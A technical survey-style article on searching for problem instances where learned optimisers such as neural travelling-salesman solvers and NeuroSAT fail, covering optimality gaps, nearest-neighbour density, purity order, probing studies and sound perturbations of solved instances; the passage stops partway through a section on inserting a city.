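# Finding the instances on which learned optimisers fail, and how such searches relate to robustness testing

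## Learned optimisers and how they fail

A learned optimiser is a trained model, or a program written by a model, that outputs solutions to optimisation problems: a delivery route, a packing of goods into containers, a schedule for power stations. Researchers build them because designing a good solution method by hand takes expertise and long tuning, and because a trained network can work through many problems at once on a graphics processor. On random test problems the best of them come within a fraction of a percent of the optimum. On other problems of about the same size a learned optimiser can return an answer several times too expensive, and a small body of research looks for such problems on purpose. (The phrase "learned optimiser" also names learned update rules for training neural networks, and optimisers that arise inside trained models; neither sense applies here.)

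### Instances, tours and formulas

An instance is one concrete problem to solve. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP) it is a list of n cities with their coordinates. A feasible solution is any answer that obeys the rules, which for the TSP means a tour: an order that visits every city exactly once and then returns to the start. The cost of a tour is its length,

L = d(c1, c2) + d(c2, c3) + … + d(cn, c1),

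where d is the straight-line distance between two cities. The optimum is the smallest cost that any tour achieves. Five cities allow 12 different tours and twenty cities about 60 million billion, and no known algorithm finds the optimum of every instance in time that grows only polynomially with n. Exact methods, such as the program Concorde, guarantee the shortest tour and may take very long over it. Heuristics give up the guarantee to save time, and nearly all learned optimisers are heuristics in this sense.

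Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must be true at once. For example, "(a or b or not c) and (a or c)" is satisfiable because setting a to true makes both clauses true, while "(a) and (not a)" is unsatisfiable because a can't be both true and false.

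### Four kinds of learned optimiser

The simplest hand-written rule for the TSP is nearest neighbour, which always goes from the current city to the closest one not yet visited. Many neural solvers keep that loop and replace the distance with a learned score. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) introduced a standard example in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*. An encoder turns each city's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers and updates all the vectors together, so that each depends on the whole layout. A decoder outputs the probability of going to each unvisited city next, given the first city, the latest city and a summary of the map. Training needs no solved examples. The network samples a tour, and the training program compares its length with that of a tour the best earlier version built on the same instance, then makes the choices in the shorter tour more probable. For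 50-city tours, training took 100 epochs of 2,500 batches of 512 new instances, or 128 million instances, all from one random process. Other neural solvers start from a complete tour and keep improving it. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 344 methods of all these kinds in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*.

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, the best-known early neural network for SAT. NeuroSAT treats a formula as a graph, with a node for each clause and each literal (a variable or its negation), and an edge wherever a literal occurs in a clause. Nodes exchange messages along the edges for 26 rounds. The network then computes a numerical vote for each literal and averages the votes to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. The training formulas came in pairs that differed in a single negation, one satisfiable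 and one not, so that the network could not infer the answer from crude statistics such as the number of clauses.

Optimisation proxies imitate a solver for continuous or mixed-integer programs. In power dispatch, for example, the input is the demand at each point of the grid and the output is how much each generator should produce. An engineer solves many cases with the slow solver and trains a network to reproduce the results. Unlike a tour-builder, the network can output an infeasible dispatch, one that breaks the physical limits of the grid.

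Some learned optimisers are heuristics that a large language model writes as code. The model proposes small programs, a script runs them on a fixed handful of sample instances, and the model alters or recombines the best ones for the next round. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, tested several such systems on online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must be packed before the next appears. The sample consisted of five instances whose item sizes all came from one family of distributions. On new instances with uniformly distributed sizes, a heuristic from the system Evolution of Heuristics used 5.2% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the hand-written best-fit rule, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it, used 1.7% more. With lognormal sizes, the evolved heuristic used 1.3% more and best-fit 1.9% more, so the evolved heuristic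 was specialised rather than poor overall.

### The optimality gap

A tour of length 32 means nothing until someone knows how short a tour could have been. The usual score is the optimality gap of a solver M on an instance x:

gap(M, x) = (cost(M, x) − opt(x)) / opt(x)

Five cities lie in two rows, with A (0, 0), B (6, 0) and C (12, 0) in one and D (9, 4) and E (3, 4) in the other. Neighbours within a row are 6 apart, and the diagonal legs (A to E, E to B, B to D, D to C) are 5 long. Starting from A, the nearest-neighbour rule visits E, B, D and C, taking a leg of 5 over one of 6 at each choice, and then returns from C to A, a leg of 12. The total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 12 = 32. All five cities lie on the boundary of a trapezium, so the shortest tour follows that boundary. It runs A, B, C, D, E, A and has length 6 + 6 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 28. The gap is 4/28, or 14.3%.

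Doubling every coordinate turns the two lengths into 64 and 56 but leaves the gap unchanged. This is why Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, score solvers by the ratio rather than the difference, which would double. Extending the strip to the right widens the gap. With seven cities the lengths are 48 and 40, a gap of 20%, and the gap approaches one third as the strip grows. In the best tour, city B is not next to either of its nearest neighbours. Trained networks also have trouble with instances that contain many such cities (those of low nearest-neighbour density).

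The nearest-neighbour rule can do far worse than it does on the strip. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy*, cite the known guarantee: a nearest-neighbour tour is at most ½(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) times as long as the optimum, and on some families of instances the ratio does grow with log n. For 100 cities, the guarantee allows a tour 300% longer than the optimum. The average gap on 100 randomly placed cities is about 25%, according to measurements in *A survey on deep learning-based algorithms for the traveling salesman problem* (Sui, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Trained networks usually come with only an average like this, and no worst-case guarantee.

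A solver with a low average gap on random instances can do much worse on others. One neural solver in the survey by Ba and colleagues, GenSCO, had a gap of 0.033% on random 1,000-city instances. On instances of 1,000 to 10,000 cities from public benchmark libraries, its average gap was 35%, worse than the nearest-neighbour rule's 27%. The second test also used one model for all sizes and left out a local clean-up step, so the drop in performance comes partly from the stricter protocol and partly from the larger instances.

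### Three meanings of "hard"

Researchers call instances hard for largely unrelated reasons, and a search for one kind of hardness may not find the others.

The oldest meaning of hardness is a long running time for an exact solver. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) define hardness as the processor time a given solver takes to solve an instance, including the time to prove that no better solution exists. Their search produced a 20-city instance that takes Concorde 8.0 seconds, while the slowest of the 58 classical benchmark instances they measured has 229 cities and takes 2.2 seconds. The distances in the 20-city instance are arbitrary whole numbers, so they need not match any placement of cities on a plane. They stress that hardness always belongs to a solver and an instance together, because for any single instance there is some algorithm that has the answer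 stored and returns it at once. An instance that is slow for Concorde may also have a shortest tour that is easy to find, since Concorde may find that tour early and spend the remaining time ruling out the alternatives, which heuristics don't do.

An instance is hard for a heuristic when the gap between the heuristic's solution and the optimum is large, and for a construction network, running time is a nearly useless measure of this. The network makes n decisions for n cities, and each decision runs the same layers over the same number of vectors, so moving the cities does not change the number of multiplications. In timings from Sui and colleagues, the network of Kool and colleagues took 0.478 seconds on the benchmark instance rat195, which has 195 cities, and produced a tour 17% longer than the optimum. On d198, which has 198 cities, it took 0.474 seconds and produced a tour 435% longer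 than the optimum. Size does not explain the second gap, since even a version trained only on 20-city instances averages a gap of 66% on random 200-city instances. Running time does carry some information for other learned optimisers. Improvement methods run for as long as the user allows, and an LLM-written heuristic is ordinary code that can slow down on awkward inputs.

A SAT verdict is either right or wrong, so a learned solver fails when it gives the wrong one. NeuroSAT classified 85% of its 40-variable test formulas correctly, but it was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and only 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues found that the network almost never outputs "satisfiable" until its internal state has settled on an assignment, so it typically fails by missing a solution. Wrong "unsatisfiable" verdicts are also harder for a user to catch, because a proposed assignment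 can be tested clause by clause, but an "unsatisfiable" verdict alone gives the user nothing to test.

All three kinds of hardness depend on the solver, and for a trained network they also depend on its training. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports an example with *POMO*, another network that builds tours city by city. For the same number of cities, its gap was 0.85% on uniformly scattered cities and 7.0% on clustered ones. For a version trained on clustered cities, the same uniform instances were harder than the clustered ones, with gaps of 3.2% and 2.6%.

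### The cost of a reference solver

Calculating the gap requires opt(x), which is hard to compute for the TSP. In practice it comes from a reference solver, either Concorde or the heuristic LKH, whose tours are so close to optimal that researchers commonly treat them as the optimum. This is fast for small instances. Sui and colleagues report that Concorde takes 0.22 seconds on 100 random cities, not much more than the 0.17 seconds taken by the network under test.

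The time needed to compute reference solutions grows with instance size and with the number of instances to score. Each first-stage search by Fravel and colleagues tries 15,000 candidates. At 0.22 seconds each, the reference solutions for one such search would take a little under an hour. On library instances of 1,000 to 10,000 cities, Ba and colleagues gave LKH a time budget proportional to the number of cities and recorded an average of about 600 seconds per instance. At that rate, 15,000 reference solutions would take about 104 days on one machine.

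Searchers therefore use reference solutions that take less computation than the optimum, which biases the score in a predictable direction. If the reference tour is longer than the optimum, the measured gap is too small. In the five-city example, starting the nearest-neighbour rule from B gives a tour of length 30.85. Scored against that, the tour of length 32 appears to be 3.7% too long, when it is actually 14.3% too long. Zhang and colleagues knowingly accept this error. They give a copy of the network a few extra training steps and measure how far the original falls behind the copy. Since the copy cannot beat the optimum, the result never exceeds the true gap, so an instance that scores badly is one on which the network does badly. However, an instance on which the network and its copy fail alike gets a clean score. A theoretical minimum, such as the one in the bin-packing figures above,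 can make the waste look larger than it is, because it may be lower than any packing can achieve. Searchers can avoid having to solve each new instance by starting from a solved one and making only sound perturbations, which are changes after which the correct answer is still known for certain.

### The search problem

With these pieces in place, the hunt for failures is itself an optimisation problem, one level up. Fix the solver M and a set S of permitted instances, and

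maximise gap(M, x) over all x in S.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same formulation for hand-written heuristics in computer networks, but maximises the difference between the optimal result and the heuristic's result instead of the ratio. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) applies the formulation to neural solvers. It maximises the network's loss, and S is the set of changed versions of one given instance. Setting up such a search involves three choices.

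The meaning of a failure depends on the permitted set S. If S holds every instance of a given size, the search may return one that no user would ever meet. If S holds only close relatives of the training instances, the search may miss whole regions where the solver breaks down. Liu and colleagues control the size of S with one number, the largest distance allowed from some training instance. At zero, S holds only the training instances, and as the number grows, S expands to include every instance. A search restricted to realistic instances can still find failures almost as large as an unrestricted one. Namyar and colleagues studied a rule that Microsoft uses to route traffic and found demands for which it carries less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's capacity. When they allowed only realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites communicate, the gap shrank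 by less than one percentage point.

The search objective can be the gap, the plain difference, a proxy for either that takes less compute, a wrong verdict or a running time. Each objective leads the search to different instances, for the reasons given above. For example, a search for instances that Concorde solves slowly is not directed towards layouts like d198.

The last choice is the search method. A white-box search uses the network's gradients to decide which way to move each city. A black-box search only runs the solver and looks at the result, which is all that most LLM-written code allows. For some solvers, one can write both the solver and the optimum as constraints and pass the whole problem to an exact program, which may be able to prove that S contains no worse instance than the one it found. Without such a proof, a search shows only that an instance this bad exists, and the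 true worst case may be worse. Namyar and colleagues present the 33.9% as a lower bound of this kind.

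## Structural measures that predict failure

A search would need far fewer reference solutions if a property of an instance predicted that a solver would do badly on it. For a travelling salesman map, this property would be a number computed from the layout of the cities, and a searcher could generate maps with extreme values of it. Hardness scores based on a solver's own results can identify bad instances, but they don't show what those instances have in common. Li and Zhang looked for a common property, proposed nearest-neighbour density, and explained why it should affect trained networks.

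### Nearest-neighbour density

Take the shortest tour of an instance and check, for each city, whether its nearest neighbour is one of the two cities beside it on the tour. The nearest-neighbour density ρ is the share of cities that pass this check:

ρ = (number of cities next to their nearest neighbour on the optimal tour) / n

If several neighbours tie as a city's nearest, the city contributes the fraction of them that are beside it on the tour. In the five-city example of the previous section, A and C contribute one each. D and E contribute a half each, because each has two nearest neighbours and only one is beside it. B contributes nothing, because neither of its nearest neighbours is beside it. The density is 3/5. Extending the strip only adds more cities like B, so the density falls to 3/7 with seven cities and keeps falling as the strip grows.

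Random maps have a much higher density. Li and Zhang measured an average of 0.869 for 20 cities placed uniformly in a square and 0.874 for 50, and normally distributed cities gave nearly the same values. Benchmark library instances with up to 400 cities vary more, from 0.7555 for pr107 to 0.9583 for pr144. The instance a280, a drilling plan in which many holes form parallel rows, is also low at 0.7952.

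Li and Zhang also derive a lower bound for large uniform maps. With n cities in a square of side 1, a city's nearest neighbour is on average 0.5/√n away, its second-nearest 0.75/√n and its third-nearest 0.9375/√n. Each city has two tour legs, and adding up half of both legs over all the cities gives the length of the tour. For a city beside its nearest neighbour, the two legs are at least as long as the first and second distances, and half their sum averages (5/8)/√n. For any other city, they are at least as long as the second and third distances, and half the sum averages (27/32)/√n. The shortest tour has length close to β√n, where β is a constant that researchers estimate at 0.7124. Putting these together gives

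(5/8)ρ + (27/32)(1 − ρ) ≤ β, and so ρ ≥ (27 − 32β)/7 ≈ 0.60.

The figure of 0.60 is uncertain because it depends on a numerical estimate of β. With the best proved upper limit on β that Li and Zhang cite, 0.90304, the bound would be negative and therefore useless. The derivation also uses the same average distances for both groups of cities, although a short tour will tend to bypass a nearest neighbour where this adds little length. Measured densities are far above 0.60. Li and Zhang conjecture that the expected density rises with n and that the density of a large random map settles at a limit above 0.87. Their measurements fit this, apart from a dip of 0.0009 between 20 and 25 cities.

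### Why uniform training could favour greedy steps

Nearly all neural routing solvers train on uniform maps, where about 87% of cities are next to their nearest neighbour on the best tour. A network can usually shorten its training tours by giving nearby cities a high probability. Li and Zhang argue that networks learn this pattern as a shortcut and then apply it to maps where it is wrong, and they call the resulting solvers "overly greedy". Larger uniform training maps would not help, because this share varies less from map to map as the number of cities grows from 50 to 1,000, so they would contain even fewer exceptions.

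The 87% overstates how often the greedy step is correct, because every city has two neighbours on the tour and the nearer one may be the city visited just before it.

Li and Zhang first checked the idea by running a transformer network on 10,000 uniform 50-city maps. They counted a tour as defective if its gap exceeded 0.1%. Maps with low density generally had a higher share of defective tours. This is good evidence for a link, since all the maps came from the same random process as the training data. But a defective tour may be only slightly more than 0.1% too long, so the test provides little evidence about large failures.

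### Two kinds of low-density map

To get large failures, Li and Zhang built maps with much lower densities in two ways.

One construction starts from a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. A program builds the network by adding nodes one at a time, preferentially linking each to nodes that already have many links. It then assigns every pair of nodes u and v a target distance of exp(−k(deg u + deg v)), where deg is a node's number of links and k is a positive constant, so well-connected nodes should end up close together. A spring-based layout algorithm converts these distances into coordinates, producing a crowded centre with increasingly sparse surroundings and a density of about 0.75. A good tour has to cross between the sparse and crowded regions at the right places, and the distance to the next city is a poor guide to choosing them.

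The other construction imitates the rows of holes in a280. Half of the cities are evenly spaced on the line y = x and the other half on y = x + 0.05. Suppose there are 50 cities and both rows run from x = 0 to x = 1. Neighbours in the same row are 0.059 apart, while the nearest city in the other row is usually only 0.042 away, so almost every city's nearest neighbour is in the other row. But all 50 cities lie on the boundary of a thin parallelogram, so the shortest tour follows that boundary, up one row and down the other. The tour crosses between the rows only at the two ends, and only one city at each end is visited immediately before or after its nearest neighbour. The density is therefore 2/50, or 0.04.

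On this map, the nearest-neighbour rule produces a tour of length 3.72, which is 27% longer than the shortest tour (2.93). The tour starts in the lower left corner, zigzags between the rows to the top, and then has to return in a single leg of length 1.45.

Li and Zhang state that the density is 2/n "when n is sufficiently large", but this is wrong if the rows stay a fixed distance apart. Adding cities brings neighbours in a row closer together without bringing the rows closer. With 82 cities, neighbours in a row are 0.0354 apart, the same as the distance between the rows. Beyond 82, every city's nearest neighbour is in its own row and beside it on the tour, so the density jumps to 1 and the map becomes easy for a greedy rule. The formula 2/n holds from 44 to 80 cities. To keep the density low on larger maps, the vertical offset between the rows (0.05 here) must stay below 4/(n − 2). Elsewhere,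 Li and Zhang correctly state that the rows must be closer to each other than the cities within a row. Their experiments used 50 cities, so the error does not affect them.

### Results on the constructed maps

The test maps were variations on the two-row layout. A generator chose the slope and separation of the rows at random, moved some cities a long way and the rest slightly, and rotated the whole map. The resulting maps have densities from 0.06 to 0.90. Li and Zhang tested six networks on 1,000 of these maps, 1,000 scale-free maps and 1,280 uniform ones, all with 50 cities. Following earlier work, they also used a fourth set, in which each city has a uniformly random position plus a normally distributed shift.

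The table gives the average gaps, in percent, before any retraining. Each network built a single tour by greedy decoding, which means always moving to the city it gave the highest probability, which may not be the nearest.

| Network | Uniform | Scale-free | Two-row | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP-GNN | 4.227 | 14.238 | 40.945 | 19.189 |
| TSP-Transformer | 0.248 | 2.968 | 29.838 | 30.730 |
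| POMO | 0.365 | 6.143 | 9.992 | 3.460 |
| Pointerformer | 0.371 | 7.212 | 30.933 | 24.722 |
| CycleFormer | 0.593 | 13.008 | 70.228 | 72.752 |
| CycleFormer, large | 0.207 | 9.592 | 93.356 | 60.573 |

The large CycleFormer has the smallest gap on uniform maps, 0.207%, and the largest on two-row maps, 93.356%. POMO has a gap of 0.365% on uniform maps and the smallest gap on two-row maps, 9.992%. Anyone choosing a network by its results on uniform maps would therefore have picked the one that does worst on two-row maps. Extra search at solving time helps only partly, since the large CycleFormer still has a gap of 49.9% on two-row maps with beam search, which keeps 1,000 partial tours instead of one.

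### Does density explain the failures?

The networks clearly fail on the constructed maps, but density may not be the reason, because these maps differ from uniform ones in other ways. Two-row maps are long and thin with cities in straight lines, and scale-free maps mix very different distances. Fine-tuning on the constructed maps improves most of the networks, but this doesn't show that density caused the failures, because fine-tuning would also help if the maps had merely been unfamiliar.

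The shifted maps fit the density explanation worst. Their density is 0.864, just below the 0.874 of uniform maps and far above the 0.757 of scale-free maps. If density were the main cause, the networks should do much better on shifted maps than on scale-free ones, but five of the six, all except POMO, do worse. CycleFormer, for example, has a gap of 73% on shifted maps and 13% on scale-free ones. Li and Zhang take the small drop in density as further support for their measure, but a drop of 0.01 seems far too small to account for gaps of this size.

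Scale may also predict failure. The shortest tours on the shifted maps average 1.92, compared with 5.69 on uniform maps with the same number of cities, so their cities must be much closer together. Shrinking a map leaves its density unchanged but changes the coordinates that a network receives, so the network may output a different tour.

Rotation separates density from familiarity more cleanly, because turning a map leaves its distances, and hence its density, unchanged. Density therefore cannot explain any difference in a network's gap between angles. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* reports results for the same map at six angles. On clustered 100-city maps, the gap of the network of Kool and colleagues differed by an average of 80 percentage points between its best and worst angles. The difference was 11.6 points for POMO and 2.4 points for LEHD, a network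 that recomputes its city vectors at every step.

Some of the failures are also too large for the nearest-neighbour rule to explain. On two evenly spaced rows of cities, the rule crosses the gap only if the crossing is no longer than the spacing within a row. For each pair of facing cities, the zigzag and its share of the return leg therefore add at most three spacings to the tour, while the best tour adds two. The rule can thus make such a tour at most about 50% too long. Both versions of CycleFormer average well over 50%, although the random displacements in the test maps make the comparison approximate.

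The library instance d198 is a firmer case. The network of Kool and colleagues produced a tour 435% longer than optimal on it. For 198 cities, the nearest-neighbour rule is guaranteed to produce a tour at most 350% longer than optimal, so the network's tour was worse than any the greedy rule could have produced. The density of d198 is 0.828, about the same as that of another library instance, rd100 (0.830). So low density is associated with failure, and greedy choices are plausibly part of the reason, but density cannot reliably rank maps by how badly a network will do.

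### What the networks compute

The greed explanation can also be tested by looking inside the networks. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internal vectors distinguish a good step from one that is only short. They solved thousands of random maps exactly and looked for a city from which the optimal tour and a nearest-neighbour tour continue differently. Each map with such a city supplied two examples: that city paired with the optimal next city, and that city paired with the greedy choice. To verify the labels, they solved the map twice more, once with the optimal step forbidden and once with the greedy step forced, and checked that the tour got longer both times.

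They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to use the network's vectors for the two cities in a pair to predict whether the pair was optimal or greedy. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random optimal pair above a random greedy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance alone scored about 0.5, and so did the vectors before the network had processed them. After processing, the score was 0.83 for the network of Kool and colleagues and 0.86 for both POMO and LEHD.

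The networks therefore encode more than distance, which is unsurprising because they beat the nearest-neighbour rule by a wide margin on random maps. The claim that a network is overly greedy can only mean that it relies too much on distance on unusual maps. Zhang and colleagues used uniform maps, so their experiment does not rule this out. A probe also shows only that the vectors contain information, which the network may not use.

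In the 2026 study of decision-making mechanisms, a probe could predict the city that LEHD would choose two steps later with 82% accuracy on 100-city maps. Accuracy was still 65% on the steps where LEHD had not gone to the nearest unvisited city, so a greedy rule does not account for the result. The researchers then changed the vectors of cities two to five steps along LEHD's second-choice route. This shifted LEHD's preference towards the first city on that route, although they had not changed that city's own vector. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. This is fairly strong evidence that LEHD's next step depends on where the route will go afterwards.

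POMO and the network of Kool and colleagues had little readable information about later steps. Their tours follow a fixed pattern. POMO's go clockwise around the starting city, the other network's go anticlockwise, and both swing repeatedly between the edge of the map and its interior. The study attributes this pattern to uniform training data. On clustered maps, it causes needless jumps between clusters. Moving from uniform to clustered 100-city maps raised the gap from 4.35% to 41.4% for the network of Kool and colleagues, but only from 0.57% to 1.49% for LEHD.

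This is an alternative to the greed explanation, or at least an addition to it. A network can fail by repeating a pattern that suits uniform maps, whether or not the pattern favours near cities. This might also explain why POMO does relatively well on two-row maps, where all the cities lie on or near the outer boundary and the right tour is a sweep around it. Neither study tested this.

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, catalogued what a network's vectors represent, without starting from a particular hypothesis. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each city's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and plotted where on the map each feature is active. Some features are active for cities on the outer boundary, some for cities in dense regions, and some for cities on one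 side of a dividing line. Narad and colleagues hope such features will eventually help users predict failures. So far the features are only correlated with places on the map, and nobody has shown that a missing or misplaced feature leads to a bad tour.

Zhang and colleagues found something closer to a warning sign. In LEHD, the same two of the 128 vector components carried the most weight in the probe on both 20-city and 100-city maps. Setting both to zero raised the gap on 100-city maps from 0.57% to 60.43%. In POMO and the network of Kool and colleagues, which perform less well on larger maps, the most important components changed with the size of the map. Such a change might therefore indicate that the maps are outside the range where a network works. However, the comparison covers only three networks, and fitting the probe to a new kind of map requires optimal tours for such maps. Like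 the other methods of this type, it also requires access to the network's internals and cannot predict failure on a single new instance.

### Purity order

Nearest-neighbour density has a similar drawback as a guide for searching. Computing it requires the optimal tour, and a searcher who has that tour can run the network and measure the gap directly instead of predicting it. This takes only a fraction of a second more. Density is more useful for designing families of maps such as the two-row layout, where the optimal tour follows from the geometry. But Li and Zhang prove that no efficient generator can produce all low-density maps unless NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

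In *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) propose purity order, a measure that needs only the coordinates of the cities. The purity order of a leg between two cities is the number of other cities inside the circle that has this leg as its diameter. In the five-city example, all five legs of the shortest tour have order 0. The greedy tour also has four legs of order 0, but its long return leg from C to A has order 3 because the other three cities lie inside its circle.

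Liu and colleagues computed near-optimal tours with LKH for 84 types of instance, with 20 to 1,000 cities and four distributions. They found that the share of legs with purity order k falls off exponentially:

share(k) ≈ 0.92 × e^(−2.63k)

About 92% of legs have order 0, between 6% and 7% have order 1, and about 0.5% have order 2. This pattern is called the Purity Law. The percentages hardly change with map size or distribution, and the average order stays near 0.1.

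That stability makes the law attractive for training, and Liu and colleagues use it to reward networks for building tours of this kind. It also makes the law of little use for identifying hard instances, because a quantity that is the same for uniform and clustered maps can't be used to predict that a network will fail on the clustered ones.

Purity order might still help to detect a bad tour after a network has produced one, since the check needs no reference solution. The two-row map shows that the result depends on which statistic is used. In the greedy zigzag through 50 cities, 49 of the 50 legs have order 0, a higher share than in a typical optimal tour, even though the zigzag is 27% too long. However, the return leg has all 48 remaining cities inside its circle, which raises the average order to 0.96, about ten times the usual value, and would flag the tour as bad. A tour can presumably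 be bad without containing any such leg. Liu and colleagues did not test purity order as a failure detector, so its rates of false alarms and missed failures are unknown.

### Predicting failure from graph features

A forecast must be made from the instance alone, before anyone solves it. Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness*, attempt this for problems on graphs with a method called GCO-HPIF. They test it on the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest group of nodes that are all linked to one another.

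Sharman and Hassini collected 6,135 graphs, mostly from standard collections of collaboration networks. To find the largest clique in each graph, they ran two graph neural networks (EGN and HGS) and three exact programs (Gurobi, CliSAT and MOMC). Gurobi and CliSAT succeeded on every graph. Sharman and Hassini removed the graphs that all five solvers solved, which left 3,287. They labelled 111 of these hard because EGN, HGS and MOMC all missed the largest clique.

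For each graph they computed 23 features, none of which requires solving the clique problem. The best classifier used only three: the number of nodes and the two smallest eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise the pattern of links.) On 658 graphs held back for testing, the classifier identified 18 of the 22 hard ones and raised one false alarm. That is much better than calling every graph easy, which would be right 96.7% of the time but miss all the hard ones.

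Sharman and Hassini also looked for a rule that a non-specialist could apply. Their best one flags a graph if its number of nodes is in the top quarter of the collection and both eigenvalues are in the bottom quarter. It flags 98 of the 111 hard graphs, but also about 12% of the others, some 393 graphs, so only about one flagged graph in five is hard. The number of nodes alone picks out 90% of the hard graphs, so the rule works in large part because large graphs are more difficult.

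The classifier doesn't predict the neural networks' failures as such, because its label counts a graph on which both networks fail as "not hard" whenever MOMC succeeds. The label also treats a clique one node short of the maximum as a complete failure. Training a separate classifier on each network's own gap from the maximum would be an easy fix for both problems. The features would stay the same, and they take little enough computation to screen thousands of candidate graphs.

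Training the classifier still requires solved examples, so a searcher must compute reference solutions at the start of the search. A more serious difficulty is that Sharman and Hassini drew their training and test graphs from the same collections. A search that deliberately generates graphs with extreme eigenvalues would soon produce graphs unlike those in the collections, and the classifier, itself a trained model, may fail on them. A searcher could use the classifier's predictions to decide which graphs to try first, but would still have to run the solver and compare its answer with a trusted one.

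## Perturbing an instance whose optimum is known

Sound perturbations let a searcher who has solved one instance get the answers to many others without running the reference solver again. The simplest is to rotate the map, which changes the coordinates a network receives but not the shortest tour.

### Rotating and relabelling

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* reports how much rotating a map affects four networks, all trained on uniform 100-city maps. L2C-Insert can insert a city anywhere in a partial tour, while the other three only extend the tour at its end. The researchers tested each map at six angles, and the table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between a network's largest and smallest gap on the same map.

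| Maps | L2C-Insert | LEHD | POMO | Kool and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 cities | 6.79 | 2.97 | 16.21 | 27.41 |
| Uniform, 100 cities | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.71 | 4.84 |
| Uniform, 1,000 cities | 2.89 | 2.46 | 10.36 | 4.99 |
| Clustered, 20 cities | 0.91 | 1.17 | 22.97 | 61.24 |
| Clustered, 1,000 cities | 3.45 | 3.46 | 24.60 | 113.51 |

On uniform maps, all four networks vary least at 100 cities, the size of their training maps. L2C-Insert's gap varied by 92 points at 1,000 cities on another of the study's seven layouts, although it looks stable in the table. Some of the variation may come from unfamiliar coordinates rather than orientation, because a square turned by 60 degrees no longer fits inside the original square.

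In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) avoided this problem by using only quarter turns and mirror images, which map the square onto itself. They also ran POMO in its usual mode, where it builds a tour from each starting city and keeps the shortest. Turning or reflecting the map changed the length of POMO's tour on 12.7% of 20-city maps, 50.1% of 50-city maps and 89.5% of 100-city maps. Most of these changes must have been small, since POMO's average gap on the 100-city maps was 0.348%.

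Such a change can prove an error without a reference solution. If a network returns a tour of length 7.9 for one orientation and 7.8 for another, the first tour is at least 1.3% longer than the optimum. Equal lengths don't prove that a tour is optimal, since the nearest-neighbour rule returns the same bad tour of the five-city strip whichever way the strip is turned. Running POMO on all eight orientations and keeping the shortest tour removes the failures this test detects, but takes eight times the computation.

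Instances of other problems can also be described in equivalent ways. Nair and colleagues renumbered the connection points of a 14-point power grid, which should renumber the answer without otherwise changing it. But the prediction of GridSFM-Open, an optimisation proxy for power dispatch, changed by 30 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (the part of the power that supports voltage). The proxy also failed this test on grids of the size it is meant for. Copies with random weights failed nearly the same tests as the trained proxy, so the fault lies in how the program encodes the grid, and more training data might not fix it.

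Nair and colleagues found a clearer cause of failure in DIFUSCO, a network that looks for the largest set of nodes in a graph in which no two are linked. Placing a second, unconnected graph beside the first should not affect the answer for either, but it did in 35.6% of tests, by up to four nodes. DIFUSCO normalises its scores across all nodes, so an unrelated graph can shift the scores in the original one. When they normalised within each connected part instead, the failures disappeared on the graphs they tested.

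### Three rules for formulas

Rotating an instance changes only how it is described. Geisler and colleagues introduced rules that change the problem itself but still let one determine the new answer without a solver, including three for SAT.

The first, called SAT, applies to a satisfiable formula with a known satisfying assignment. An attacker may add or remove literals freely, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. Take

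(a or b or not c) and (a or c),

with a true, b false and c true. Removing b from the first clause, removing a from the second and adding b to the second gives

(a or not c) and (b or c).

The same assignment still works, because a satisfies the first clause and c satisfies the second. The rule forbids some harmless changes, such as cutting the first clause down to (not c). The formula would still be satisfiable, but the known assignment would no longer satisfy it.

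DEL applies to an unsatisfiable formula and permits only deletions. For example,

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a)

is unsatisfiable, because a must be false and b would then have to be both true and false. Deleting b from the first clause gives

(a) and (a or not b) and (not a),

which is still unsatisfiable. Each literal in a clause is one way of satisfying it, so removing literals can only make the formula harder to satisfy. At least one literal must remain in every clause, because Geisler and colleagues treat an empty clause as absent. Emptying (not a) in the original formula would leave two clauses that a = true satisfies.

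ADC also applies to unsatisfiable formulas. It lets an attacker add, remove or alter any clauses while some group of clauses that contradict one another stays in place. The formula (a) and (not a) can therefore become

(a) and (not a) and (b or c) and (not b or a),

and no assignment will satisfy it, whatever the new clauses contain. In their experiments, Geisler and colleagues kept all the original clauses and only added new ones.

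### Inserting a city

Moving a city on a map can change the best tour in ways that are hard to foresee. Adding one is sometimes predictable. Let Z be the new city, and define the detour through Z between two existing cities A and B as

detour(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B).

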